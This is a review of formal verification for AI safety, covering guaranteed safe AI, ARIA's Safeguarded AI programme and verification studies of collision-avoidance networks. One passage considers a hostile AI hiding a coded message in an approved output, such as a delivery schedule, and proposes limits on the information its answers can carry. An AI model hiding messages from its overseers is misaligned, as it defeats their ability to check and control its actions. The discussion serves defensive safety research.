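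The lower bound on braking is also a measurement, and an oil spill could make it false. No proof inside a model can settle whether the model includes everything that can happen in reality, so a weaker form of Dickson's objection still applies even to the car.

The co-author gives the example of a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained entirely in simulation. The contact between the soft rubber and the ball was the hardest part to model, and an approximation with three extra springs was good enough for the robot to beat most human players. But a proof of safety needs a model with a certified error bound, and this approximation had none.

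Biology is the hardest test for this approach. Dalrymple and colleagues want DNA synthesis machines to reject any sequence that could help produce pathogens or toxic chemicals. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, says in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that a similar proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

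The co-author replies by narrowing the question to whether a virus can infect people at all. A program would pair every protein the virus codes for with every protein on the surface of human cells, and model each pair on a patch of membrane with a radius of 100 nanometres. If no pair could let the virus into a cell, the virus would be unable to infect people. The test would also reject some helpful gene therapies, which is acceptable in an over-approximation.

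The narrower test would not require simulating a body, so the reply defeats the strongest version of Dickson's argument. But the test would prove much less than Dalrymple and colleagues asked for, since a toxin can poison people without infecting them. The co-author admits that even this test is beyond current capabilities.

It is easier to prove that a machine cannot make certain pathogens, which Dalrymple and colleagues list among the near-term goals. Given a list of forbidden sequences, this becomes an input-output property that a verifier can check without using any biology. Compiling the list does require biology, and the proof cannot show that the list is complete.

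### Bounds on the probability of failure

Dickson accuses the proponents of promising failure rates of zero, when engineers who deal with physical systems can offer only estimates. This is partly a misreading. The definition of guaranteed safe AI also allows a proof that the probability of failure is below some number, and Dalrymple and colleagues want this number to reflect doubts about the model itself. They give a simple formula. Suppose that a controller has been proved safe for n steps in the model, and that the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. Then the controller should be safe in reality with probability at least

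$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

The braking car's network runs every half second, or 7,200 times an hour. If the model is wrong at one step in 10,000, the formula guarantees only a 49 per cent chance of a safe hour. If it is wrong at one step in a million, the guaranteed chance is 99.3 per cent. Over a thousand hours, however, the guaranteed chance of no crash is below 0.1 per cent even with the better model. The real car may be far safer, because the formula counts every modelling error as a crash and most errors don't cause one.

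Engineers have to estimate ε by observing real cars on real roads, because they can't deduce it from the model. Their estimate holds only while conditions stay similar, which is the same objection Dalrymple and colleagues raised to testing. Their approach still has an advantage over testing, because engineers can measure a quantity the model relies on, such as tyre grip, and use the result for every controller they build. But a new controller may take the car into situations where nobody has measured the grip.

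A weaker kind of guarantee is that the verifier's estimate of the risk provably approaches the correct value as the computation runs longer, with no firm bound available now. The co-author concedes that at any given moment the estimate may still have missed a way the system could fail. For a decision that must be made now, this guarantee is closer to a good test than to a proof.

### Whether the model only moves the problem

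Hatfield-Dodds argues that a world model only replaces the problem of showing that an AI is safe with the problem of showing that the model matches the world closely enough. Hatfield-Dodds would rather developers spent the time on threat modelling, which means asking what could go wrong and why each danger would or would not be a problem.

Replacing one problem with another can help if the new one is easier. The proof for the car replaces the question of whether the car is safe in all these situations with whether the brakes always deliver a given amount of braking, which engineers can investigate on a test track. For a chatbot, the new question would be how anyone in the world might act on any of its answers, and a model of that would be harder to check than the chatbot. The co-author agrees that guaranteed safe AI is unpromising for chatbots. The reply recommends it for fields with solid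 science and no chaotic dynamics, such as electrical grids and supply chains. Hatfield-Dodds's objection is much weaker in those fields.

Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, which a world model at least makes explicit. This argument is stronger against testing than against threat modelling, which also makes beliefs explicit. The advantage of a formal model over threat modelling is that a program can work out what many assumptions imply together, including combinations that no expert thought of. However, the program cannot find a danger that everyone left out of the model.

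They also argue that an AI able to threaten humanity would have to carry out complicated plans reliably, so sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. This is weak evidence that a model people can audit is possible, because the AI's knowledge might be spread across its weights in a form nobody can read, which would be no better than level 1. A hostile AI also needs only one plan that works, while a verifier has to allow for every way an approved plan could cause harm.

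Such an AI might hide something in its output that the model doesn't cover, such as a coded message in a delivery schedule. The co-author proposes requiring a proof that the AI's solution is the only correct one. The AI could then only give that answer or decline, which limits its influence to one bit of information. If a task has many acceptable answers, the verifier could instead limit how much information the AI's choice among them can carry, but this is a weaker protection.

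### Checking the assumptions at run time

A car's designers can't know in advance when it will reach a slippery road, but the car can check for signs of one. Dalrymple and colleagues propose a run-time monitor, a program that compares what happens with the world model's predictions. If the two disagree, a simpler backup system takes over. The backup must be able to bring a moving car to a safe state, because shutting down would not be enough.

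The reply to Dickson describes one such design, called the black-box simplex architecture. For example, a car might approach an obstacle at 20 metres per second on a dry road, where it needs 25 metres to stop. An unverified network drives the car, and the backup can only brake fully. Every half second, a program checks whether the backup could still stop the car in time if the network drove for two more steps. At 50 metres, two steps without braking would leave 30 metres, which is enough. At 40 metres, they would leave only 20, so the backup takes over at the next step, 30 metres from the obstacle, and stops the car 5 metres short of it.

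Dickson objected that any real-world guarantee would cover only a short time. A short time is enough in this design, because the program has to predict the network's effect only one second ahead and repeats the check for as long as the car drives. The program enforces a control envelope during the drive instead of relying on one proved in advance.

The check still depends on the brakes slowing the car at 8 metres per second squared. On a wet road where they manage only 3, the backup would start braking at 30 metres and the car would hit the obstacle at about 15 metres per second. A monitor could detect the weak braking within half a second, but no controller could then prevent the crash, because the car needed 67 metres to stop.

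A monitor for the model's assumptions is therefore useful only if it can detect a failure while a safe response is still possible. The car could test its grip by braking lightly well before it meets an obstacle. Alternatively, the backup could rely on weaker assumptions than the main controller does, as Dalrymple and colleagues recommend for self-driving cars. A backup designed for a deceleration of only 3 metres per second squared would have to begin braking at least 67 metres away. This would protect the car on the wet road but would cause many unnecessary stops on dry ones.

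### Objections that also reach region guarantees

Hatfield-Dodds says that even a small language model, with a few billion weights, is far too large for verification tools. This affects region guarantees most, because their verifiers have to analyse the network. A program that checks individual outputs against a world model avoids this problem. Hatfield-Dodds also objects that proofs treat a computer's rounded numbers as real numbers, and Szász and colleagues showed how this can undermine a region guarantee. An output check uses the number that the hardware produced, so only the checking program's own arithmetic has to be right.

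Dickson asks how anyone can know that the machine in front of them is the one in the proof. For a region guarantee, people can mostly check this with a hash of the network's file, like the one Vehicle stores, although the hardware that runs the file could still be faulty. The co-author would combine cryptographic checks with hardware that people can trust hasn't been tampered with. The objection is much more serious for a system model, because no hash can confirm that a car's brakes match the equations.

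The missing rules and data matter when someone uses a region guarantee to argue that the car is safe, but they don't affect the guarantee, which is a theorem about f.

### What happened to Safeguarded AI

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body, set out to put these ideas into practice with Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple directed. According to the programme's revised thesis, Nora Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), ARIA originally wanted to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and so build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper". In April 2025, the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) announced that nine British teams would develop methods for such guarantees.

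ARIA has since changed course twice. In November 2025, it cancelled a plan to develop specialised AI for building the models and proofs. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general-purpose AI had improved faster than expected and would probably soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA moved the plan's £18 million to the programme's tools for writing and checking models, specifications and proofs. It later dropped a second round of funding for systems that control physical processes, and turned to cybersecurity. Ammann, who has succeeded Dalrymple as director, writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

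In December 2026, ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, listed eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million in funding. The physical-world project it highlights is about pharmaceutical supply chains. Its team has interviewed more than 80 professionals, built mathematical models of supply processes, and begun working with industrial partners to build and test applications. ARIA's *Funded projects* describes work on languages for writing world models that soundly over-approximate many kinds of system. Some of these projects are finished and others are still running.

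ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress, so the change is not evidence that physical world models are impossible. But the programme's original claim about physical systems remains largely untested, and the programme now focuses on a field where the modelling problem is much smaller.

ARIA's call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), argues that attacks made only by sending data to a computer exploit code that behaves in ways its designers did not intend. Engineers can in principle describe all the intended behaviour and prove that the code never departs from it. HACMS, an American defence programme, produced verified vehicle-control software that withstood expert attacks, including attacks on a manned helicopter.

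Even here, ARIA leaves phishing, badly configured systems, compromised suppliers and physical side channels out of the model. It cites estimates that the attacks it does cover account for 30 to 40 per cent of the cost of cyberattacks. It also acknowledges that a specification may be incomplete and that a threat model may omit real attacks. ARIA plans for each team to state its threat model and spend six weeks building and verifying a component. An independent red team will then spend a week trying to break it. This plan combines proof with much of the threat modelling that Hatfield-Dodds wanted, which suggests that the two work better together than as alternatives.

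### When AI writes the proofs

Proofs about software used to take an enormous amount of work. ARIA reports that verifying the 9,300 lines of code in seL4, the core of a small operating system, took about 27 person-years. Omohundro, who also co-wrote the guaranteed safe AI paper, replied to Dickson that AI was about to change this, citing experts who expected it to prove theorems as well as a human PhD by 2026.

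AI has become far better at writing proofs. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (Ammann, 2026) reports that AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that writes proofs for the proof assistant Lean, did as well as a silver medallist at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. In a 2025 benchmark of 12,504 specifications, cited by ARIA, off-the-shelf language models given only the specification wrote verified programs for 27 per cent of the tasks in Lean and 82 per cent of those in Dafny, another verification language.

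Formal verification is now feasible for widely used software too. Ammann gives the example of zlib, a compression library found in almost every computer. A team used general-purpose AI to rewrite it in Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original data. People don't have to trust the AI that finds such a proof, because a small checking program can confirm every step.

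A proof checker confirms only that the conclusion follows from the assumptions. In a theorem about a car, unlike one about whole numbers, some of those assumptions must be based on measurements. An AI could easily prove that the car stops in time if its brakes slow it at 8 metres per second squared, but not that they will do so on a wet road. Checking the proof by computer might expose a missing case, but it would not detect a worn tyre that made the braking assumption false.

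Before the progress with proofs, Dickson had accepted that AI would help with them but doubted that it would help as much with models and specifications. The progress fits Omohundro's forecast, but it does not show that Dickson's doubt about models was wrong.

Easier deduction does help indirectly, because engineers can use models with more cases and wider ranges, and can redo a proof whenever a measurement changes. AI could also write the part of a derived-requirement proof that people have had to write themselves, which Sirman and colleagues warned takes considerable time. One of the people who wrote the reply to Dickson expects AI assistants to suggest models and to find counterexamples that reveal gaps in a specification, with people auditing the result. For the car, such an assistant might point out that the model ignores wet roads, but someone would still have to measure how well the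 tyres grip on them. Ammann expects that as AI writes more of the proofs, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit with particular care.

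## What collision-avoidance networks show

Modeling two aircraft takes a much smaller world model than modeling a virus or a power grid. A few equations describe their motion, and they only have to stay apart. Collision-avoidance networks are among the most popular test cases in neural network verification. Researchers have checked them both one decision at a time and over whole encounters, so the results can show whether correct individual decisions result in a safe flight.

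### A lookup table turned into 45 networks

ACAS Xu is the unmanned-aircraft version of ACAS X, a family of systems intended to replace the collision-avoidance equipment on today's airliners. Its designers modelled an encounter as a Markov decision process, in which each action leads to various next states with known probabilities. A program then produced the system's original logic, a table that scores every action in every state by balancing the need to prevent collisions against the need to avoid unnecessary alerts.

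Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues, in *Neural Network Verification Methods for Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Properties*, describe the ACAS Xu table as a grid of 120 million states with five scores each. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, report that the raw scores need hundreds of gigabytes, and that a table reduced by a factor of about 180 still exceeds 2 gigabytes. A recent GE Aerospace flight computer has 512 megabytes of memory, and the 45 networks that imitate the table fit into less than 3 megabytes.

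Seven quantities describe an encounter: the distance ρ to the intruder, the angle θ at which it appears, its heading ψ relative to the aircraft's own, the two speeds, the time τ until the aircraft are no longer separated in altitude, and the previous advisory. The designers picked nine values of τ and trained one network for each combination of τ and previous advisory, which leaves five inputs per network. Each network scores five advisories: "clear of conflict" (no turn), weak left and right turns at 1.5 degrees per second, and strong left and right turns at 3 degrees per second. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. If both aircraft stay at the same altitude, τ is always 0 and only five of the 45 networks are used.

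The system has failed if the aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. This is called a near mid-air collision in aviation, and studies of the networks treat it as a collision.

### Ten properties of single decisions

Katz and colleagues chose ten properties that a sensible system ought to have. Property 3 is the head-on case, with angles in radians and speeds in feet per second:

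$$1500 \le \rho \le 1800,\ \ |\theta| \le 0.06,\ \ \psi \ge 3.10,\ \ v_{\text{own}} \ge 980,\ \ v_{\text{int}} \ge 960 \ \Rightarrow\ \text{the advice is not "clear of conflict"}$$

The results for the ten properties were mixed:

| Property | Requirement | Networks checked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out |
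| 2 | Same intruder: "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | 36 | 1 proved, 35 false |
| 3 | Intruder straight ahead and closing: not "clear of conflict" | 42 | 42 proved |
| 4 | Intruder straight ahead, flying the same way but slower: not "clear of conflict" | 42 | 42 proved |
| 5 | Intruder near and approaching from the left: strong right | 1 | proved |
| 6 | Intruder far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | proved |
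| 7 | Large vertical separation: no strong turn | 1 | timed out |
| 8 | Large vertical separation after a weak left: weak left or "clear of conflict" | 1 | false |
| 9 | Intruder nearby after a weak right: strong left | 1 | proved |
| 10 | Intruder far away after a strong left: "clear of conflict" | 1 | proved |

Of the 171 checks, 130 ended in a proof, 36 in a counterexample and 5 in a timeout. Katz and colleagues later judged the 35 counterexamples to property 2 acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, even when the intruder is far away. The counterexample to property 8 was a real fault. The network disagreed with the lookup table, which simulations had also shown, and the researchers planned to fix this by retraining.

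The networks in which researchers later found collisions had not passed every check. Four of the five networks for level flight were among the 36 tested on property 2, and at least three of those four failed it. Rounding errors could also invalidate the proofs. Reluplex measured its accumulated rounding error and corrected it when it grew too large, but Katz and colleagues say this does not guarantee soundness.

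Even a perfect score on property 3 would show little about safety. The two aircraft close at 1,940 feet per second or more and, as Manzanas Lopez and colleagues point out, meet in less than a second. In that time, a strong turn moves an aircraft a little over 20 feet to the side, so two aircraft at the same altitude would pass within 500 feet whatever the network advised. A network that gave no alert until the intruder was 1,800 feet away and then advised a turn would satisfy property 3 without preventing any of these collisions.

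Katz and colleagues did not present the ten properties as a proof of safety, and named checking that the advice avoids collisions as an interesting next step. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, called the properties "only sanity checks". Yet *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification* (2023), which proposes making whole encounters a standard test, notes that researchers usually considered ACAS Xu only for open-loop verification.

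### Searching backwards from a collision

In an early closed-loop study, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues tested ten encounters, such as an intruder overtaking from behind or closing from the left. They used two reachability tools to follow every trajectory from a range of starting positions. With one tool, the aircraft's position could vary by 5,000 feet either way along one axis and 200 feet along the other. Both tools proved all ten encounters safe, but each encounter had fixed speeds, and none paired a very slow aircraft with a very fast intruder.

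Bak and Tran wanted to prove the system safe at every speed and direction in the design range. They made assumptions that favour the system: the sensors are perfect, the aircraft follows advice exactly and at once, both aircraft fly at constant speed, and the intruder flies straight. Real conditions are much harder, so the system should at least be safe under these.

Their program starts from the collision and works backwards. If the state s contains the positions and velocities of both aircraft, one second of flight under a fixed advisory u multiplies s by a matrix M_u. This matrix has an inverse, so the program can calculate exactly where the aircraft must have been a second earlier:

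$$s_{t-1} = M_u^{-1}\, s_t$$

Some of these earlier states are impossible, because the network would have given different advice there. To identify them with a finite number of network runs, Bak and Tran round the state before it reaches the network, at first to steps of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees. The program runs the network on each rounded state, discards the states where the advice is not u, and repeats the calculation from the rest. If a chain of states reaches back to a distance of more than 60,760 feet, where the system is not yet active, a complete encounter can end in a collision. If no chain reaches that far, the rounded system is safe.

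Starting the search from collisions keeps it manageable because collision states occupy a tiny part of the state space. Bak and Tran covered all of these states with 1,267,200 small sets. When the program finds a collision in the rounded system, it replays the encounter on the original networks with exact numbers. If the aircraft miss each other in the replay, the program halves one of the rounding steps and searches again. Bak and Tran proved that this procedure eventually yields either a proof for the rounded system or a real failure of the original one.

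The method usually found a failure of the original system in less than a minute. In one encounter, the aircraft flies at 140 feet per second and the intruder at 1,113. The networks output a turn command almost as soon as the intruder comes into range, but the aircraft is too slow to get clear, and the two come within 309 feet of each other. Bak and Tran suggest that a longer range might prevent this.

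### A turn back into danger

They found another encounter more worrying. The intruder approaches from behind at 1,100 feet per second, while the aircraft flies at 114 and has already cleared the intruder's path. If r is the position of the intruder relative to the aircraft and v its relative velocity, and both fly straight on, their smallest distance will be

$$d_{\min} = \frac{|r_x v_y - r_y v_x|}{\sqrt{v_x^2 + v_y^2}}$$

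With the starting values that Bak and Tran give, this comes to about 4,260 feet. But when the intruder is 54,540 feet away, the network commands a weak right turn for 47 seconds. It then commands mostly strong right turns, which bring the aircraft back into the intruder's path. The distance between the two aircraft shrinks to 254 feet.

The network that first orders this turn is the one for level flight after "clear of conflict". Katz and colleagues had proved property 6 on that network, using about 50 hours of computing time. Property 6 requires "clear of conflict" if the intruder is between 12,000 and 62,000 feet away, at least 40 degrees off the nose, and flying in the opposite direction to within 0.3 degrees, with both speeds in the permitted range. This encounter meets every condition except the one on direction, so the property does not apply. The intruder's heading differs from the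 aircraft's by 17 degrees.

Allowing every heading would have made property 6 false and exposed the dangerous turn. It would also have prohibited turns the aircraft needs, because an intruder on a true collision course from behind would satisfy the wider condition. Separating the harmless headings from the dangerous ones requires calculating where the two aircraft are going, as the formula for d_min does. A designer who expects intruders to change course might still want an alert at 4,260 feet, but not one that removes the gap between the aircraft.

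A third encounter shows a weakness that local robustness checks would miss. The intruder is slower this time, at 390 feet per second, and the encounter lasts 159 seconds. Shortly before the end, the intruder passes directly behind the aircraft, and the angle θ jumps from −180 to 180 degrees. At the same moment, the advice jumps from weak left to strong right. Both values of θ describe the same direction, but they lie at opposite ends of the network's input range. A small ball around one doesn't contain the other, so the network could be robust at both and still change its advice between them. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause of the collision.

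All these speeds are within the range the designers trained the networks for, but some are extreme. In the turn back into danger, the aircraft is flying at 78 miles per hour and the intruder at 750, close to the speed of sound. The example proves that the system can cause a collision, but it does not show how often this would happen.

### What proof and simulation added

Since many failures involved a slow aircraft, Bak and Tran tried again with the aircraft's own speed restricted to 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. With finer rounding, the program checked 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes on a large server and proved the rounded system safe. Between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, the proof failed, and the program found a collision in the original system at 964 feet per second. The two aircraft were 498.5 feet apart when they reached the same altitude, 1.5 feet inside the limit.

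Teuber and colleagues object that a proof about networks with rounded inputs covers only a surrogate, because the original networks receive exact numbers. Bak and Tran replayed the collisions on the original networks, so the objection affects only the proof, and engineers could avoid it by installing the rounded version, as Bak and Tran suggest. Bak and Tran's model also checks for a collision only once a second. At these speeds, two aircraft on opposite courses can cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone in about half a second, so a proof about continuous flight would need an extra margin.

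To compare the search with testing, Bak and Tran simulated 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters. In level flight, each batch contained 17.07 collisions on average, so plain simulation over the whole design range would have revealed a problem. When the altitude separation was changing, the average was 0.07, and most batches contained no collisions.

The simulations could also have led an engineer to conclude wrongly that fast aircraft were safe. In 150 million simulated level encounters, no aircraft faster than 452 feet per second had a collision, but the backward search found a collision at 882. When altitude changed, the fastest aircraft to collide in the simulations flew at 343 feet per second, compared with 964 in the search.

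The original evaluation used 1.5 million encounters, with realistic flight patterns and noisy sensors, to measure how much the system changes the overall risk of collision. A system can lower that risk and still cause some collisions that would not have happened without it.

### HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS

Three years earlier, Julian and Kochenderfer had proved a similar system safe. Because the real ACAS X was still under development and partly confidential, they built two open-source systems modelled on early versions of it. HorizontalCAS advises on turns and VerticalCAS on climbing and descending.

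Their method combines region guarantees with a model of the aircraft. For HorizontalCAS, they divided the possible positions and headings of the intruder into 74.1 million cells. For each cell, a network verifier determined which advisories the networks could give anywhere inside it, which took 14.8 billion queries and 227 hours of processor time. A reachability program then used these results to compute, second by second, which cells the aircraft could reach. The set of reachable cells stopped changing 115 seconds after the aircraft lost vertical separation. This final set is an invariant that contains no collision, so the proof has no time limit, and it guarantees a separation of at least 1,046 feet.

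The proof holds for one pair of speeds, 200 feet per second for the aircraft and 185 for the intruder. It failed when the speeds were equal, when the turn rates could deviate slightly from their nominal values, or when the measured position could be wrong by up to 5 per cent. These failures may come only from the method's approximations. Julian and Kochenderfer could allow for slightly imprecise turns after retraining the networks to alert earlier, but the retrained networks gave more alerts.

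Bak and Tran later used their own program to prove, in 61 seconds, that the rounded ACAS Xu system is safe at the same two speeds, 200 feet per second for the aircraft and 185 for the intruder. Yet the same networks steer an aircraft into a collision when it flies at 114 feet per second and the intruder at 1,100. A closed-loop proof can therefore be correct and still cover too few encounters, just as property 6 did for single decisions.

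VerticalCAS shows that a change outside the networks can determine whether the system is safe. For intruders in level flight, Julian and Kochenderfer proved it safe with a pilot who responds immediately, even if the pilot's acceleration differs from the expected value by up to 5 feet per second squared. With a three-second delay, they found that collisions were possible. For example, the network may advise a descent because the intruder is just above, while the pilot is still following earlier advice to climb. Once the aircraft has climbed past the intruder, the network may reverse its advice, and the pilot's delayed response is wrong again. Adding a simple rule that blocks a second reversal made the system provably safe again. The networks were the same in all three cases.

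### Rules derived from the motion of the aircraft

Teuber and colleagues tested a different set of vertical networks with VerSAILLE, their method for turning a proved control envelope into a rule for single decisions. These networks have six layers of 45 neurons, while those in Julian and Kochenderfer's proof have five layers of 25. The rule derived from the existing envelope for vertical avoidance contains up to 112 conditions, far more than any of the ten properties. It covers relative altitudes of up to 8,000 feet and times of 6 to 40 seconds before the aircraft meet.

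For intruders in level flight, two of the eight networks obeyed the rule everywhere:

| Previous advisory | Result | Regions with counterexamples | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | safe | none | 0.35 |
| Do not descend | safe | none | 0.28 |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 49,428 | 5.45 |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 34,658 | 5.18 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 5,360 | 4.05 |
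| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 11,323 | 4.89 |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 5,259 | 3.66 |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 7,846 | 4.45 |

A region here is a piece of the input space where the network is linear and gives forbidden advice for at least one input. Regions differ in size, so the counts do not measure how often a network would fail in flight. For each of the six unsafe networks, though, Teuber and colleagues give an encounter that ends in a collision. In one, an aircraft has been told to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more. The network reverses this to a descent, and the two aircraft collide six seconds later. Four of the other five also involve a reversal.

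"Safe" has a limited meaning in the table. The analysis ignores the "clear of conflict" advisory, which leaves the pilot free to do anything. When Teuber and colleagues also allowed the intruder to climb or descend, they found collisions even for the two networks listed as safe.

Each of Teuber and colleagues' counterexamples starts from a state inside the envelope's invariant, combined with some previous advisory. The envelope could have kept the aircraft safe from there, but they did not show that an aircraft following the networks from the start of an encounter would ever reach that state. Bak and Tran's collisions do not have this weakness, because they are complete encounters that start outside the system's range. Because Teuber and colleagues' starting states may be unreachable, the six failures do not contradict Julian and Kochenderfer's proof for VerticalCAS, which followed encounters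 from their start, covered smaller networks and assumed a narrower range of pilot responses.

VerSAILLE's verifier, like Reluplex, checked a single pass through the network. It found the dangerous reversals because its rule was derived from the aircraft's equations of motion, whereas Katz and colleagues had chosen plausible situations by judgement. This counts against judgement as a source of specifications, but not against region guarantees. The comparison is not controlled, since the ten properties were checked on horizontal networks and the derived rule on vertical ones.

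### Agreement with the table

Engineers could also avoid choosing properties and require the networks to reproduce the lookup table. Christensen and colleagues do this for HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS with a design called a Safety Net. A program runs the network on every grid point and stores the correct advisory wherever the network gets it wrong. In flight, the stored advisories override the network's. In the best designs, the network was right on at least 97 per cent of the points, so the network and the stored advisories together take up far less memory than the table, almost a thousand times less for HorizontalCAS.

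An earlier Safety Net for ACAS Xu used region guarantees for the same purpose. Its developers divided a restricted set of fixed-speed encounters into 304,000 boxes. For each box, verifiers checked that the network could give only advice consistent with the table. These checks also cover the points between the grid points, which the newer exhaustive check does not.

Either version makes every covered decision correct by the table's standard, so the aircraft is as safe as the table, which may not be safe enough. Julian and Kochenderfer point out that the table's scores weigh the probability of a collision against the drawbacks of alerts, whereas a formal proof has to exclude every possible collision, however unlikely. Teuber and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the original ACAS X proposal was unsafe even without neural networks. Bak and Tran searched only the networks, so some of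 the collisions they found may also come from the table rather than from its compression.

### From prototypes to aircraft

The ACAS Xu networks imitate an early prototype, and HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS are simplified research systems, so none of these results applies directly to equipment in service. According to Christensen and colleagues, the state spaces in the full specifications are up to 10,000 times as large as those of the two research systems. Checking every cell or grid point would be correspondingly harder.

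The idealised flight conditions make the proofs weaker evidence about real systems, but they do less to weaken the evidence from collisions. A proof that assumes perfect sensors and a straight-flying intruder leaves out most real encounters, and Julian and Kochenderfer's proof for HorizontalCAS failed as soon as they relaxed such assumptions. A real system must handle an intruder that flies straight, so a collision with one is a fault even if every other encounter goes well.

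## When a region guarantee holds in deployment and when it fails

The collision-avoidance networks have only five inputs each, so one region can span a system's whole operating range. An image classifier has hundreds or thousands of inputs, and researchers usually verify it only in small balls around known images. Such proofs protect people after deployment only if the real input lies in a verified region, the guaranteed output is the right one, and the installed program computes the function that the verifier analysed. The verifier also has to finish the proof, and whether it does can depend on the random seed used in training.

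### Balls around known images

Suppose every input runs from 0 to 1 and a verifier can handle boxes 0.1 wide in each direction. A network with two inputs needs 100 such boxes to cover its input space, and one with five needs 100,000, which is feasible. The images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, have 28 by 28 pixels, so a network that reads them needs 10⁷⁸⁴ boxes. If a verifier proved robustness in one box around each of the 60,000 training images, the proofs would cover less than 10⁻⁷⁷⁹ of the input space.

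This comparison is too harsh, because almost all of those inputs are noise that no camera or scanner would produce. Cordeiro and colleagues argue that a specification should cover only the inputs a network will encounter, which usually make up a small part of the input space. Usually, though, nobody has a precise mathematical definition of those inputs, so researchers use small regions around the training examples instead.

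Small certified balls around test images cover few other real images, because real images are much farther apart. In *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen (2025) measured the distance from each MNIST test image to its nearest neighbour. Even in the closest pair, one pixel differs by 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1. Le and Cao tested such digits at radii of 0.006 to 0.008, about forty times smaller. If a verifier certified balls of that size around any 9,999 of the 10,000 test images, the remaining image would lie outside all of them, and a newly written digit almost certainly would too.

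Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen acknowledge that certificates on a test set give no guarantee for other inputs, and that designers use them to estimate a network's robustness and compare it with other networks. A certified share of 80 per cent suggests that about 80 per cent of similar new images would also be robust, but it does not prove that any particular one is.

The problem disappears when a network has few inputs. One benchmark in the 2026 verification competition has control systems with two to six state variables, and each task is to determine whether a property holds for every state within fixed limits. Ladner and colleagues report that the best tools settled all 12 tasks, proving six properties and refuting six.

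### Requirements for every input

Another response is to drop the reference images and state a requirement for the whole input space. In *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, Boetius and Leue (2023) point out that only a network that gives every input the same label can meet the obvious requirement, which is that any two inputs within a small distance δ of each other get the same label. For example, an image of a 3 can be turned into an image of an 8 by changing all its pixels gradually. With δ = 0.1, ten steps are enough, because no pixel has to change by more than 1. Each step has to preserve the label, so the 8 gets the same label as the 3.

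A workable version limits how much the scores may change instead of fixing the label:

$$\|x - x'\|_\infty \le \delta \ \Rightarrow\ \|f(x) - f(x')\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

This formula contains f twice, whereas an ordinary region guarantee contains it once. Boetius and Leue show how an ordinary verifier can still check it. They build a small network by hand that takes an image and a list of pixel changes, and outputs the original image and the changed one. Each image goes through its own copy of the trained network. Another hand-built network subtracts the largest difference between the scores from ε. Together, these parts form a single network with one output, and the requirement holds if that output is never negative. The hand-built parts need only sums, maxima and minima, which ReLUs can compute exactly, since max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + b. The same construction works for other requirements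 that compare several inputs, including some definitions of fairness.

The combined network has twice as many inputs and ReLUs as the original, and its region is the entire input space. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen note that verifiers for global robustness can handle only smaller networks than verifiers for local robustness can. The competition has only recently begun to support such properties. Ladner and colleagues describe a specification format, released in 2026, that can refer to several copies of a network, and new benchmarks that use it to check the ACAS Xu networks for monotonicity. Only six of the 13 competing tools scored any points in the track that contained these benchmarks.

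### Networks that abstain near a boundary

The chain from the 3 to the 8 breaks if the network may abstain somewhere along it. Cullen and colleagues describe a form of global robustness that allows this. For any two inputs within ε of each other, the network must give the same answer or abstain on at least one.

In the two-input network from the discussion of region guarantees, the output y is the difference between two class scores, and it changes by at most twice the distance the input moves. Suppose the network answers "class 1" when y is above 0.5, "class 2" when y is below −0.5, and abstains in between. For the answer to switch from one class to the other, y must change by more than 1, so the input must move by more than 0.5. Two inputs within 0.5 of each other therefore can't receive conflicting answers, wherever they are. At (1, 0.5), the scores are 1.5 and 0.5, which differ by 1,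 so the network answers. At (1, 0.2), they are 1.2 and 0.8, which differ by only 0.4, so it abstains.

Every answer from such a network has a guarantee, even for inputs unlike any in the training data. A network that always abstains would also satisfy the requirement, so a network's usefulness depends on how often it answers real inputs, which engineers can only estimate by testing. According to Cullen and colleagues, methods of this type can be ten times as fast as randomized smoothing, but they support fewer architectures and often certify smaller distances.

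### Certifying each input on arrival

A program that computes a certificate for every incoming image also avoids the coverage problem, because the image is always at the centre of its own ball, but the main obstacle is speed. In 2022, Fischer and colleagues proposed one way to save time, which Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen describe. Before deployment, a program verifies thousands of balls around training images and records the sets of values they produce in a middle layer of the network. It enlarges these sets into templates and proves that everything inside a template gets the same label. When a new image arrives, the verifier works through the layers and stops as soon as the set of values produced by the image's ball fits inside a template.

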